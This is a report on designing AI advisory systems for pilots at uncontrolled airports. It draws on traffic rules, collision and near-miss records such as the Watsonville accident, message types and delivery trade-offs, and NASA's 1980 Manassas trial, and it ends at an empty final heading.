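# AI advisory systems for pilots at uncontrolled airports: benefits, automation complacency and assurance

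## Airports without a control tower and what an advisory system is

A non-towered airport, which pilots also call an uncontrolled airport, has no control tower or has one that is closed for the night. No controller tells aircraft when to land or in what order. Pilots keep apart by looking out of the window, flying a standard path around the runway and announcing their position and intentions on a shared radio frequency. An AI advisory system for such an airport would track traffic, monitor the radio and tell pilots what they may have missed. The pilots would remain responsible for keeping clear of one another.

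Most airports have no control tower. In *Air Traffic by the Numbers* (2025), the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, counted 5,146 public-use airports and 527 control towers. About 90% of public-use airports have no tower, and the share rises to about 97% when the 14,336 private airports are included. It is higher at night because some towers operate only part of the day. Non-towered airports also far outnumber towered ones in *Operational Integration Potential of Regional Uncrewed Aircraft Systems into the Airspace System* (2023), which covers Germany, Texas and California. Some non-towered airports are busy, such as Marana Regional Airport in southern Arizona, which had tens of thousands of takeoffs and landings a year according to Montoya Bryan's *Only 10% of airports actually have air traffic control towers* (2025), written after two small planes collided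 over one of the airport's runways.

### An arrival from ten miles out

A light aircraft such as a Piper Apache, approaching a one-runway airport from the southeast at 120 knots, covers ten nautical miles in five minutes. In that time, the pilot has to choose a landing direction, find the other traffic and fit in with it.

The pilot first checks the wind, because aircraft normally land into it. Many airports have an automated weather station that broadcasts wind, visibility and cloud height by radio. The pilot may also be able to ask a UNICOM, a nongovernment ground radio station, for the wind and the recommended runway. A UNICOM operator does not have to answer, and no standard governs what the answer contains. Some airports have an automated UNICOM, which the pilot triggers by clicking the microphone button. Suppose the wind is from the south, so the pilot picks Runway 17. The number means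 that an aircraft landing on it flies a compass heading of about 170 degrees.

The pilot then tunes the common traffic advisory frequency (CTAF), the channel on which everyone near the airport talks and listens, and makes a self-announcement. Based on the FAA's model calls in *Services Available to Pilots*, part of its manual for pilots, the call for this flight would be: "Strawn traffic, Apache Two Two Five Zulu, ten miles southeast, two thousand five hundred, descending, landing runway one seven, Strawn." The airport's name, Strawn, comes at both ends because nearby airports can share a frequency, and a pilot who misses the first word still needs to know which airport's runway 17 the speaker means.

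Real radio calls typically give the airport, the aircraft, its position and the pilot's intention, but pilots shorten or drop parts, change the order and add filler, according to *Language Conditioning Improves Accuracy of Aircraft Goal Prediction in Non-Towered Airspace* (2025). Even a complete call can be unclear to some pilots. Pilots flying an instrument approach, a published descent path that they follow on their instruments, often give their position by a named waypoint. A pilot without instrument training may not know where that is, so the FAA asks for direction and distance from the airport instead.

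Radio calls only supplement a pilot's basic duty to look out for other aircraft. Under the eCFR's *Right-of-way rules*, section 91.113 of the US regulations, everyone operating an aircraft must keep watch "so as to see and avoid other aircraft" whenever the weather permits. This duty, called see-and-avoid, applies to pilots flying by instruments under a controller's clearance as well as those flying by sight. A radio call helps by telling the other pilot where to look. According to *Operations in the vicinity of non-controlled aerodromes* (2025), from Australia's Civil Aviation Safety Authority (CASA), such "alerted" see-and-avoid increases the likelihood of seeing another aircraft eight-fold.

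The Apache is now near the traffic pattern, the rectangular path around the runway. It levels off at pattern altitude, usually 1,000 feet above the airport for propeller aircraft, and joins the downwind leg at a 45-degree angle opposite the middle of the runway. The downwind leg runs parallel to the runway, in the opposite direction to landing. When the aircraft is alongside the landing end of the runway, the pilot starts to descend, then turns left onto the base leg, at right angles to the runway, and left again onto final, the straight path to the threshold. An aircraft that has just taken off and is staying for another landing climbs straight ahead on the departure leg, then turns left onto the crosswind leg and left again onto downwind. Pilots announce their position on downwind, base and final, and again when clear of the runway.

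If everyone flies this rectangle at the same height and in the same direction, pilots know where to look for each other. The FAA calls a common altitude the key factor in minimizing collision risk at these airports. But it also recommends that jets fly at least 500 feet above the other aircraft, ultralights at least 500 feet below them, and gliders on a tighter circuit inside the rectangle. Helicopters may fly a lower pattern on the opposite side of the runway. An advisory system that flagged every deviation from the standard pattern as a problem would be wrong much of the time.

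Many light aircraft also carry ADS-B. ADS-B Out broadcasts the aircraft's position, and ADS-B In receives other aircraft's broadcasts for display in the cockpit. Not every aircraft has it, and Daleo (2026) reported in November that a wider US requirement might slip into 2027 (*Congress' ADS-B Mandate May Not Happen This Year, Senator Says*).

A near miss at Birchwood Airport in Alaska, described in the Department of the Interior's *Non-Towered Airport Operations* (2024), shows that an ADS-B display can reveal traffic that a pilot can miss even when using the radio and keeping a lookout properly. The pilot had called at eight miles, at five miles and on entering downwind, and had seen both of the other aircraft in the pattern. On downwind, the pilot dropped about 200 feet below pattern altitude to keep the Cessna ahead in view, then glanced at the display. It showed traffic 100 feet directly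 above but had given no audible alert. The pilot looked up through the skylight, saw nothing and suspected a false target, but still made a steep descending turn toward the runway. The other Cessna had in fact been overhead. This is one pilot's report, and the department's view that a collision was likely is a judgment.

### What the rules require

Much of what the Apache's pilot did was optional. The FAA describes the full procedure in Advisory Circular 90-66C, *Non-Towered Airport Flight Operations* (2023), but notes there that the contents "do not have the force and effect of law". The few binding rules are mainly the right-of-way rules and section 91.126 of the eCFR, *Operating on or in the vicinity of an airport*, which applies in Class G (uncontrolled) airspace. The FAA applies that section's direction of turns to non-towered airports in other classes of airspace.

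| Matter | US regulations | Advisory Circular 90-66C |
|---|---|---|
| Lookout | Pilots must see and avoid other aircraft when weather permits | Keep lights on to help others see the aircraft |
| Turns | Airplanes approaching to land turn left, unless the airport's signals or markings indicate right | Fly the whole standard pattern |
| Joining the pattern | No set entry | Enter level, at pattern altitude, 45 degrees to downwind |
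| Radio | Two-way radio only where a tower is operating | Listen and self-announce from about ten miles out |
| Straight-in approach | No ban | Avoid it in visual flight; otherwise call at 8 to 10 miles and coordinate |

An aircraft with no radio may lawfully use most non-towered airports, so there may be traffic nearby even when the frequency is quiet. The circular is less clear than the table about whether pilots who have radios must use them. One paragraph describes CTAF procedures as "required" for aircraft that have radios. In another, the FAA warns that failing to make the recommended calls has contributed to near collisions and could count as careless and reckless operation, which a separate regulation forbids. The sensible reading is that silence alone does not violate section 91.126, but a pilot who has a radio, stays silent and endangers someone may be held responsible under the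 other regulation.

The harder case is the straight-in approach, in which an arriving aircraft skips the pattern and flies directly along the extended line of the runway. Under section 91.113, an aircraft on final approach has the right-of-way over others in the air or on the ground. When two aircraft are approaching to land, the lower one has priority, but its pilot may not use that to cut in front of an aircraft on final. The FAA advises against flying straight in when others are in the pattern and the weather is good enough to fly by sight, and says a pilot who does so anyway has no particular priority over aircraft in the pattern.

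The rule does not specify how far from the runway final begins. In a drawing in the circular, the final leg starts where the base leg meets it, so an aircraft six miles out would not yet be on final. But the FAA provides the drawing only to illustrate terms, and pilots routinely announce a "six-mile final". As a result, two pilots can each believe that the other should give way.

Instrument approaches regularly produce this conflict because many lead straight to a runway, sometimes not the one in use. Controllers cannot warn the arriving pilot because they have no information on local traffic at a non-towered airport. *Towards Automated Air Traffic Safety Assessment Around Non-Towered Airports* (2026) describes an example at Half Moon Bay, California, where one aircraft was flying a straight-in instrument approach to Runway 30 while another flew circuits. The arriving pilot reported a four-mile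 final. Twenty-two seconds later, the other pilot announced the turn to crosswind, at the far end of the runway. Just over two minutes after that, the arriving pilot, now two miles out, saw traffic turning final just ahead and warned of a go-around (abandoning the landing to climb away) if the runway was not clear in time.

The arriving pilot's first two calls in the transcript are also inconsistent. The first gave a distance of twelve miles, and the second, 26 seconds later, was "coming up on 6-mile final". Covering six miles in that time would take more than 800 knots, and the aircraft was flying at about 75. The pilot may have misjudged a distance, or the speech recognition or time stamps may have been wrong. A person or machine relying on those two calls would have had a poor idea of when to expect the aircraft.

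Australia requires more radio use. Aircraft flying by sight must carry a radio near certified and military aerodromes, among other places, according to CASA's *Be heard Be seen Be safe*. Inside designated Mandatory Broadcast Areas, every pilot must broadcast when entering the area, joining the pattern, flying a straight-in approach, clearing the runway, starting to taxi and entering a runway for takeoff. Elsewhere, pilots must broadcast whenever it is reasonably necessary to avoid a collision. Some Australian aerodromes also have a unit that automatically answers a pilot's call with the aerodrome's name or a short tone, which confirms that the pilot is on the right frequency. In Europe, many aerodromes without air traffic control have a flight information officer on the ground, who passes wind, runway and traffic information by radio but does not clear anyone to land.

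### Advice, control and commands

An advisory system gives pilots information or recommendations, but it does not control the aircraft or take over responsibility for separation. A tower controller, by contrast, decides the order of landings and issues clearances that pilots must obey. Where the FAA has delegated the job to the tower, controllers also separate aircraft flying under instrument rules.

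Collision avoidance equipment differs in another way, because it gives instructions rather than advice. Airliners carry a system called TCAS, which tracks nearby aircraft through their transponders, the radios that answer its signals. If another aircraft comes dangerously close, TCAS issues a "resolution advisory", an instruction to climb or descend. Despite the name, crews must follow it at once, even against a controller's instruction, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft.

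Humans already fill the advisory role at some airports in Alaska, where FAA specialists talk to pilots on the CTAF. Under *Advisory Services*, the agency's instructions to them, the specialist gives the wind, the altimeter setting, the runway best aligned with the wind and any known traffic that may be a collision hazard. The pilot may use a different runway, and the specialist then tells the other traffic concerned. The specialist may not approve or disapprove a practice instrument approach.

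An advisory system gives pilots four kinds of message, each requiring more of the system than the one before. Suppose the Apache is on downwind when another aircraft appears on a straight-in approach. The first kind of message is airport information, such as "Wind one eight zero at eight, runway one seven in use," which the pilot can check against the windsock. The second is a traffic position, such as "Cessna, four-mile straight-in final, runway one seven," which requires the system to locate the aircraft correctly and match it to the right call sign.

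"Possible conflict on final" is a hazard warning. It depends on a prediction of where both aircraft will be in a minute or two and a threshold for how close is too close. The Birchwood display gave roughly this level of warning, flagging the traffic and leaving the pilot to decide whether to believe the alert and which way to turn.

"Extend downwind, follow the Cessna" is a recommended action. To give it, the system has to choose a maneuver for the Apache's pilot and predict what the Cessna's pilot will do next, though it cannot instruct either of them. The recommendation is advice as long as the Apache's pilot may decline it, but a pilot with only a few seconds to decide may treat it much like an order.

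## Finding out how pilots decide and where collisions happen

To judge an advisory system, its developers and regulators need to know what information pilots near non-towered airports already have when they make a decision, and how often those pilots get into trouble without the system. Accident and incident records are a good source on how pilots get into trouble, but a poor guide to how often it happens.

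### Five decisions

An arriving pilot has to choose a runway, a way into the pattern, a place in the landing order and a distance to keep from other aircraft, and then decide whether to land or go around. Some of the best evidence on how pilots make these choices comes from NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), which collects pilots' confidential accounts of incidents they were in. For *Runway Transgressions at Non-Towered and Tower-Closed Airports* (2003), ASRS analysts telephoned 51 people who had reported runway conflicts at airports with no working tower. They asked everyone the same questions, including what influenced the choice of runway, what alerted the pilot to the other aircraft and what each side did to avoid a collision. A developer could ask pilots at a trial airport much the same questions.

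To choose a runway, a pilot needs to know the wind, the runway others are using and any local rule. In the interviews, pilots cited wind 38 times and the direction of other traffic 19 times. In light winds, these two can favor opposite ends of the same runway. One pilot heard a weather broadcast that favored Runway 6, couldn't make out anything on a crowded frequency, announced downwind, base and final, and landed. A small Piper was just turning off at the far end after landing on Runway 24, the same strip used in the opposite direction. Aircraft were using one runway in opposite directions in 14 of the 51 cases. The people who reported those 14 cases rated six of them as 4 or 5 on a five-point hazard scale, compared with six of the 23 cases in which everyone was using one runway in the same direction. These numbers are small, but they are consistent with the expectation that head-on encounters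 are more hazardous.

A pilot who judges the wind correctly can still choose the wrong runway because of local rules. At Telluride, Colorado, an arriving pilot tried to land on Runway 9 and met an aircraft taking off in the opposite direction, then tried Runway 27 and had to break off because another aircraft was taxiing back along it. The pilot learned afterward that all landings there are on Runway 9. Knowing which runway is busy can also mislead pilots. Australian Aviation's *Fatal Caboolture collision caused by lack of awareness, says ATSB* reports that Australia's regulator decided to remove the term "active runway" from its guidance after a fatal collision at Caboolture in Queensland. The old guidance gave no practical advice to pilots using a secondary runway. An advisory system that announces one runway as "in use" should not imply that the others are empty.

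A pilot joining the pattern needs to know where the other aircraft are, and they may not be flying the standard rectangle. In the 1970s, NASA researchers measured flight paths in three dimensions at airports with and without towers. According to *General aviation air traffic pattern safety analysis*, the patterns were "highly divergent from the expected standard pattern", and the way pilots flew them could affect whether they saw each other. The measurements are half a century old, but they don't depend on pilots' memories.

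Landing order and spacing depend on time as well as position. In NASA ASRS's *Non-Towered Airport Hazards* (2025), an instructor in a Cessna 172 on downwind heard a corporate jet call eight miles out, inbound to the opposite end of the runway. The instructor offered to circle and let the jet land first, but its crew told the instructor to go ahead. By the time the Cessna was over the runway, the jet was on a three-mile final. The instructor hurried, bounced, missed two turnoffs and ran into the dirt between two taxiway lights. The radio had worked, and both sides knew where the other was and what it intended. Apparently neither had compared the jet's arrival time with the time the Cessna needed to land and clear the runway.

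A pilot deciding whether to go around needs to know if the runway will be free in the next few seconds, which often depends on what someone else intends to do. NASA ASRS's *Non-Tower Airport Incidents* (2008) includes an example from Albert Ellis Airport in North Carolina. The pilot of a Cessna Cardinal saw a regional jet waiting to depart and tuned a second radio to hear its crew talking to a controller. The Cardinal pilot announced base and final, then heard the jet's crew announce that they were taking the runway. The Cardinal went around and moved to the right, and the jet took off less than 500 feet to its side. A third pilot had told the crew about the Cardinal and got no answer. The Cardinal pilot already knew where the jet was and that its crew intended to depart, but could not tell whether they had heard any of the calls, which no traffic display shows.

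### How often aircraft collide

Midair collisions cause a small share of deaths in general aviation, which is roughly all civil flying apart from airlines and charter. The FAA's *General Aviation Safety Fact Sheet* (2025) ranks them ninth among causes of fatal accidents from 2014 to 2023, far behind loss of control, which ranks first.

The newest fatal accident rate for all causes is 0.58 per 100,000 flight hours in 2025. *Testimony of James A. Viola* (Viola, 2026), given to a US Senate subcommittee in June 2026 on behalf of aircraft manufacturers, reports this preliminary FAA estimate, which also covers on-demand charter. The Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association (AOPA) has complete figures for 2023. AVweb's *GA Accident Rates Fall, Flights Increase* reports them as 1,097 accidents, 186 of them fatal, in 28.4 million hours, or 0.65 fatal accidents per 100,000 hours. The FAA gives 0.71 for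 its fiscal year 2023, which began three months before the calendar year.

A collision rate requires a separate count. The retired engineer Ron Wanttaja made one for AVbrief's *On the Record*, using the database of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US accidents. He found 144 midair collisions among about 22,000 accidents from 2008 to 2020. Nobody died in 62 of the collisions. The count includes some foreign accidents, collisions during formation flights and balloons that bumped into each other. That is about 11 collisions a year, or very roughly one per 2.5 million flight hours at the 2023 level of flying.

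Fewer than a third of the 144 collisions happened in a traffic pattern, which is fewer than four a year. The United States has about 4,600 public-use airports without a tower. If these collisions were spread evenly among them, each airport would have less than one in a thousand years. Collisions are therefore too rare for a trial lasting a few years, even at a hundred airports, to show that an excellent advisory system reduces them.

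Flight hours are also a poor denominator for this purpose, because pilots fly most of them away from any traffic pattern. Takeoffs and landings would be better, but a non-towered airport has no controllers to count them.

### Where they collide

In *Mid-Air Collision Risk And Areas Of High Benefit For Traffic Alerting*, Kunzi and Hansman (2011) of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology reviewed ten years of accident and incident reports to find where a cockpit traffic alert would help most. They placed 59% of the midair collisions in NTSB records in "the airport environment", along with 64% of the near midair collisions (NMACs) that pilots reported to ASRS and 47% of those in the FAA's NMAC database. ASRS and the FAA define an NMAC as an estimated separation of less than 500 feet both horizontally and vertically.

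The 59% is hard to reconcile with the AVbrief count, in which less than a third of collisions were in the pattern. The periods differ, and the airport environment may include aircraft that are arriving or leaving but not in the pattern. But Kunzi and Hansman, in *ADS-B Benefits to General Aviation and Barriers to Implementation*, describe the same 59% as collisions "in the pattern", so the definition may not explain the whole gap. A developer should not quote either number as the share of collisions that a system at the airport could prevent. A more useful finding for a developer may be that the alerting equipment of the time did badly in the pattern because its position data were not good enough. Kunzi and Hansman expected ADS-B's much finer data to fix that.

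Earlier research by the Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB), cited in its report *Safety in the vicinity of non-towered aerodromes* (2010), found that 80% of midair collisions happened in the circuit area. Two-thirds of those, or about half of all midair collisions, happened on the turn from base to final. The Watsonville collision, described below, was of this kind.

### Near collisions and lookout

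Near collisions are more common than collisions and so more useful for finding out what goes wrong, but their frequency is uncertain. AOPA's *It's a jungle out there* puts US midair collisions at fewer than 20 a year and guesses that there are dozens or possibly hundreds of close calls. In an AOPA survey of 710 pilots in Alaska, almost half reported a near miss in the previous five years. But AOPA let them count any nearby aircraft they had not been aware of and set no distance, so the answers cannot be compared with counts of NMACs.

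The ASRS report set on non-towered airports contains 50 recent reports that NASA staff pick for relevance. In the June 2008 edition, eight of the 50 synopses describe aircraft using the same runway in opposite directions. Nine others mention a radio call that was missing, or a radio that was absent, faulty or on the wrong frequency. These counts show which problems to design for, but they can't be used to calculate how often those problems occur. NASA ASRS warns that reporting is voluntary, that some groups of pilots report more readily than others and that nobody checks the accounts. The number of reports on any problem is therefore only a minimum for how often it occurs.

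The ATSB's 2010 study is larger and covers all of Australia. From 2003 to 2008, the ATSB received 709 reports of airspace-related occurrences at or near non-towered aerodromes. They included 60 serious incidents and six accidents, four of them midair collisions and two ground collisions. Communication problems contributed to 388 of the 709, and in 146 a pilot did not have the radio on the right frequency. A collision avoidance system gave an alert in 87 cases, and in over half of those the alert was the crew's only sign of the other aircraft.

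The 709 reports came from 231 aerodromes, with no more than 26 from any one aerodrome in six years. Airline crews filed a large share, which the ATSB attributed to better reporting habits rather than greater danger. The study also predates a rule change in June 2010 that required radios at many more aerodromes, so communication failures may make up a smaller share of incidents today. In a talk for the ATSB, Ungermann (2025) reported an increase in runway incursions and near collisions at uncontrolled aerodromes in 2023 and 2024, including three events involving Dash 8 airliners, two of them at Mildura. Ungermann gave no flight totals to compare the increase with.

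The ATSB found that in nearly three quarters of the near collisions reported to it, at least one pilot had no warning that another aircraft was near. In the ASRS interviews on runway conflicts, nothing had alerted the pilot in 35% of cases. Radio information from the CTAF, a UNICOM or a similar source had alerted the pilot in 26%, a call from another pilot in 14% and the pilot's own lookout in another 14%. The last figure doesn't measure how often looking out works, because a pilot who sees the other aircraft in good time usually has nothing to report.

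Inexperience and heavy traffic explain few of these incidents. The pilots interviewed had a median of 1,740 flight hours, 71% had used the airport more than five times before, and 82% of the incidents happened in low to moderate traffic. NASA ASRS suggested that pilots may not expect a conflict at a quiet, familiar airport. Obstructions mattered more. Trees, terrain, buildings or a hump in the runway contributed to 45% of the conflicts, compared with 4% in a parallel study of airports with towers. At one airport with a humped runway, an airline crew lined up at one end could not see a Piper Cherokee taking off toward them from the other.

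In flight, pilots have trouble spotting small aircraft at a distance. The NTSB has issued a safety alert telling pilots not to depend on vision alone, and *Flying* links the alert to fatal collisions, including two in 2015. The ATSB reconstructed what two pilots could have seen before a midair collision in which both aircraft had ADS-B Out but neither had ADS-B In. According to the ATSB's *Visibility study highlights how ADS-B IN can assist pilots*, a traffic display with an audible alert would have directed each pilot to the other aircraft much earlier than they could have seen it.

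### The Watsonville collision

On August 18, 2022, a Cessna 152 and a Cessna 340 collided about 150 feet above the ground on final approach to Runway 20 at Watsonville, California, killing all three people on board the two aircraft. The sky was clear, visibility was ten miles, and both pilots were using their radios on the right frequency. The accident is especially useful to designers of advisory systems because the usual explanations, such as poor visibility or a lack of radio communication, do not apply.

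The single-engine Cessna 152 was flying circuits. The twin-engine Cessna 340 was arriving straight in and kept up a ground speed of about 180 knots until the collision. The table follows the order of calls in the NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Final Report*. The gaps of 19 and 13 seconds between the later calls also come from the report. The other times are rough estimates from the distances the pilots announced and the Cessna 340's speed.

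| Call | Time before collision | What the other pilot could infer |
|---|---|---|
| Cessna 340: ten miles east, straight in for Runway 20 | About 200 seconds | Someone is coming for the same runway, at an unknown speed |
| Cessna 152: crosswind | More than 140 seconds | Someone is flying circuits |
| Cessna 152: downwind | More than 80 seconds | That aircraft will soon turn toward final |
| Cessna 340: three miles, straight in | About 60 seconds | The arrival is close, but one or two minutes away depending on speed |
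| Cessna 152: turning left base | About 40 seconds | The paths are about to cross |
| Cessna 340: one mile, looking for the traffic on left base | About 20 seconds | The arriving pilot has not seen the Cessna 152 |
| Cessna 152: has the Cessna 340 in sight, behind | Just under 20 seconds | The Cessna 152 is ahead |
| Cessna 152: going around | About 5 seconds | The Cessna 152 is no longer landing |

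The calls gave positions and intentions but never a speed. An FAA handbook quoted by the NTSB gives 80 to 90 knots as a usual pattern speed for high-performance aircraft with retractable landing gear. An aircraft three miles out is two minutes from the runway at 90 knots, so a pilot on downwind might reasonably expect to land first, but at 180 knots it is only one minute away. Nobody knows what the Cessna 152's pilot assumed. The pilot could in principle have worked out the other aircraft's speed from the time between the ten-mile and three-mile calls, but few pilots would do that while flying a circuit.

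The Cessna 340's pilot had more information. An air traffic controller had been following the flight by radar and advised caution when ending the service because other aircraft were in the pattern. The crosswind and downwind calls then indicated that one of those aircraft would turn onto final at about the time the Cessna 340 arrived. The pilot did not slow down, and at the accident site the flaps and landing gear were still up.

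The most useful message would probably have been one to the Cessna 152's pilot on downwind: "Traffic three-mile final, one eight zero knots, one minute from the runway." It had to come before the turn to base, about 40 seconds before the collision. A system tracking both aircraft by ADS-B could have given a similar warning earlier, soon after the downwind call, and the pilot could then have stayed on downwind until the faster aircraft had passed. The system could also have warned the Cessna 340's pilot that a much slower aircraft was about to turn in ahead. It is impossible to know whether either pilot would have acted on these warnings, and the controller's caution had evidently not been enough.

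By the one-mile call, both pilots knew about each other, so more information would not have helped much. The Cessna 152's pilot announced a go-around, a witness overhead saw the Cessna 340 try to turn right, and its wing hit the 152's. An advisory system that intervened at that point would have had to correctly tell each pilot which way to go.

The NTSB gave the probable cause of the Watsonville collision as the Cessna 340 pilot's failure to see and avoid the Cessna 152 while flying straight in. Its analysis also discusses the Cessna 340's speed and notes that the pilots did not speak to each other until the last mile, but the probable cause mentions neither. Flying's *…And Avoid* called the report inadequate for leaving out the speed, the limited radio exchange and the Cessna 152 pilot's decision to continue, which is partly unfair because the analysis covers the first two. Anyone who sorts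 accidents by probable cause alone would classify Watsonville as a case of poor lookout and miss the reason an advisory system might have helped.

Even the wording of the last call is uncertain. The final report quotes the Cessna 152's pilot as saying "you are coming at me pretty quick", while the NTSB's *Aviation Accident Preliminary Report* has "coming up on me pretty quick". The preliminary report also omits the call on turning base, which marks the last moment when a warning would have been useful. Developers who build test cases from accidents should use final reports and, when available, the recordings.

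### Airport managers' view of radio use

Airport managers' reports are more reassuring. For *Airport Advisories at Non-Towered Airports* (ACRP Synthesis 75, National Academies Press), researchers contacted the managers of 204 non-towered US airports with at least 50,000 takeoffs and landings a year, and 165 took part. Of those, 97% said pilots at their airport consistently announced their intentions on the CTAF, and 85% said pilots generally followed published procedures.

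In the ASRS interviews, by contrast, 53% of pilots complained that the other party had not made its position clear, and 12% admitted to having been on the wrong frequency themselves. Both sets of answers can be true, because the managers were describing a normal day and every pilot interviewed had been in an incident. The 97% is also a share of airports, not of pilots or calls. The manager of an airport with 50,000 movements a year could fairly say that pilots announce consistently even if 1% of those movements, or 500, were silent. Managers also have other work and do not listen all day, and they cannot hear a pilot who is calling on the wrong frequency.

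To find the share of aircraft that make no radio calls, a developer has to match recorded calls with recorded flight paths at the same airport, including the paths of aircraft without ADS-B. Recorded calls alone are not enough because they cannot reveal an aircraft that never calls. The study does not settle the question either. Its appendix, National Academies Press' *NASA Aviation Safety Reporting System Reports Filed at Airports in Study*, includes only incident reports from the airports in the study in which an airport advisory, or the lack of one, played a part. It leaves out reports about pilots' own announcements.

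The survey is better evidence on the advice airports already give. Only 35% of airports offered spoken advisories, although 95% of managers thought them necessary. The National Academies Press' *Conclusions and Future Research* gives the likely reasons as untrained staff and fear of liability, including the worry that a pilot would treat the advice as a controller's instruction. An automated system might solve the staffing problem, but it would raise the same liability question. The researchers left pilots' views to later work, so the 95% figure does not show that pilots want spoken advice.

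The table below lists the main types of failure described in these sources, with an example of each. In several cases, the pilot had plenty of information but lacked one particular item.

| Failure | Example | Missing information |
|---|---|---|
| Fast straight-in arrival catches a slower aircraft in the pattern | Watsonville | The arrival's speed or time to the runway, and an agreed landing order |
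| Aircraft use one runway in opposite directions | Landings on Runways 6 and 24 | Which end others are using |
| Pilot misses a local rule | Telluride | The airport's usual landing and takeoff directions |
| Pilot is on the wrong frequency | A Cessna 172 landing toward a DC-3 that was lined up to take off | That the pilot's calls are reaching nobody |
| Aircraft has no radio, or its pilot stays silent | A Piper Cub without a radio and a Cessna 172 | That the aircraft exists, and where it is |
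| Departing aircraft takes the runway in front of a landing one | Albert Ellis | Whether the departing crew has heard the calls |
| Obstruction hides the other aircraft | Cherokee taking off beyond a hump | Whether the far end of the runway is occupied |
| Landing aircraft has too little time to get clear | Cessna 172 and corporate jet | Time needed on the runway compared with the jet's arrival time |
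| Vehicles are on the runway | Airliner crew on the wrong frequency breaking out of cloud above snowplows | Whether the runway is clear |

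## Choosing what the system tells pilots

A developer has to decide which of these missing items an advisory system will supply, and whether every pilot on the frequency or only one will hear them.

### Four kinds of message

Airport information is the easiest message to get right because the system needs only weather sensors and a list of runways. It helps most when a pilot has nobody to ask on the frequency. But it can lead a pilot to use a runway in the opposite direction from other traffic, as when the weather broadcast favored Runway 6 while a Piper was using Runway 24.

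A pilot given a traffic position knows that another aircraft is there and where to look for it. That would help with the Piper Cub that had no radio, or the Cherokee taking off beyond a hump in the runway. The danger is that the position may be old or wrong. Flight Safety Australia describes a pilot who reports turning base while still well outside the usual path. Another pilot on downwind cannot see the aircraft, trusts the call and turns base too, and the two aircraft converge. A system that took its positions from radio calls would repeat the first pilot's mistake, and a pilot might believe it more readily when it came from the system. A position also leaves out what the other pilot intends to do next, which an ordinary radio call includes.

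A hazard warning can compare the time one aircraft needs with the time until the other arrives, so the pilot does not have to. Its weakness is the threshold for triggering it. In *Towards Automated Air Traffic Safety Assessment Around Non-Towered Airports*, the instructions to the language model define "danger" to include any missing position call, on crosswind as well as on the later legs. That may be reasonable for reviewing recordings, but in a cockpit it would produce a warning every time a pilot skipped an optional call. If the threshold is too strict, pilots may take the system's silence to mean that nobody is near.

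A recommended action saves the pilot time working out a response, but it is also the message that does the most harm when it is wrong. "Extend downwind, follow the Cessna" works only if the Apache's pilot can see the right Cessna. If there are two, the pilot may follow the wrong one. Any aircraft behind the Apache on downwind also has to fly farther out, even though the system is not addressing it. The Cessna's pilot may also go around, which would make the advice obsolete within seconds.

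Traffic positions with a speed or a time to the runway look like the best choice for a first system. They would have supplied the information that was missing at Watsonville, and the pilot can check them by looking out of the window.

### Everyone on the frequency or one cockpit

The system can speak on the CTAF, where everyone hears it, or send its message to a display or headset in one aircraft. Pilots need only a radio to hear a broadcast, and most already have one. The broadcast also adds to the calls they already listen to. AOPA advises arriving pilots to use those calls to build a mental picture of the traffic on the way in.

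The drawback is that broadcasts take up airtime, and two people transmitting at once on the same frequency usually block each other. A pilot writing in Air Facts Journal counted about one call every seven seconds on a busy frequency, and could make out nothing for 20 of the last 138 seconds. Pilots at workshops held by CASA, Australia's regulator, raised the same problem, according to its *Communication and sharing airspace*. An automatic voice could easily make this worse, since a ten-second traffic report every 20 seconds would take up half the airtime.

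One solution, described in the expired US patent *Automated air-traffic advisory system and method*, is for the system to monitor the CTAF and shorten its messages when the frequency is busy. This leaves room for pilots' own calls, but it gives pilots the least detail when there is the most traffic.

A message sent to a single cockpit takes up no radio time, and the system can phrase it from that pilot's point of view, such as "traffic, two o'clock, one mile". But only aircraft with the equipment can receive it, and the other pilot does not know it was sent. The table shows how these differences affect each kind of message.

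| Message | Voice to everyone on the CTAF | Message in one cockpit |
|---|---|---|
| Airport information | Everyone hears the same runway, but repeats use up airtime | Available at any time, but may name a different runway from the one others are using |
| Traffic position | Both pilots can hear it, but each must work out which reports matter | Can leave out irrelevant traffic, but the other pilot may remain unaware |
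| Hazard warning | Can alert both pilots at once, but others may think it is meant for them | Clear about whom it concerns, but may alert only one of the two |
| Recommended action | Others know what the pilot may do next, but a wrong call sign could move the wrong aircraft | Private, so two pilots with different products could receive advice that conflicts |

The broadcast is better for anything pilots need to agree on, such as the runway or the landing order. Frequent position updates would overload a shared channel, so cockpit delivery suits them better.

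### NASA's trial at Manassas

NASA developed a broadcast system with the FAA and tested it on real traffic in the summer of 1980 at Manassas Municipal Airport in Virginia. The airport had no control tower and handled an estimated 200,000 takeoffs and landings a year. Pilots announced themselves on a UNICOM channel shared with three other airports. *Automated Pilot Advisory System* (Parks and Haidt, 1981) gives the full account of the system.

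NASA wanted a system that a county or private owner could afford, and set a limit of $50,000 in 1975 dollars. The radars best suited to the job, which could filter out reflections from the ground, cost more than $250,000 or had a range of less than 1.8 nautical miles, according to Parks in *Automated Pilot Advisory System Test and Evaluation at Manassas Municipal Airport*. So NASA bought a radar made for boats, put up a metal mesh screen to block the lowest part of the beam, and wrote software to remove the remaining clutter. The experimental equipment cost about $120,000, roughly 60% of it for computers and test gear.

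The radar worked from reflections, so it could detect aircraft that had no transponder. Three receiving antennas, tilted at different angles, let the system distinguish aircraft at pattern altitude from those above it. The antennas turned once every two seconds and the system used one per turn, so it updated each aircraft's position every six seconds. A computer then assigned each aircraft to a leg of the pattern.

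Every 20 seconds, a synthesized voice reported how many aircraft were on each leg, followed by the distance, direction and heading of any others nearby. A typical report included "One aircraft on final. Aircraft zero point five miles north heading northeast." The system could not identify aircraft by call sign, so pilots had to work out which reported aircraft was theirs. Every two minutes, it gave an airport report with the time, wind, altimeter setting, temperature and "favored runway". The business that ran services at the airport could add a recorded message, for example that someone was mowing.

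These messages were only of the first two kinds. An earlier NASA concept, described in Parker's *NASA study of an automated Pilot Advisory System*, also included warnings of midair collisions, but the message formats at Manassas did not. The trial therefore does not show how pilots would respond to hazard warnings or recommended actions.

After a year of tests with three light aircraft at its Wallops center, NASA ran the system at Manassas between June 23 and August 16, including six continuous weeks at eight hours a day. On the busiest day, July 13, traffic exceeded 50 takeoffs and landings an hour for five hours and peaked at 70. Several reports that day covered ten aircraft, the design limit. Some took more than 20 seconds to read out, and the system delayed the next report until the current one had finished. Accuracy during those five hours was the highest of the trial.

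### What the results mean

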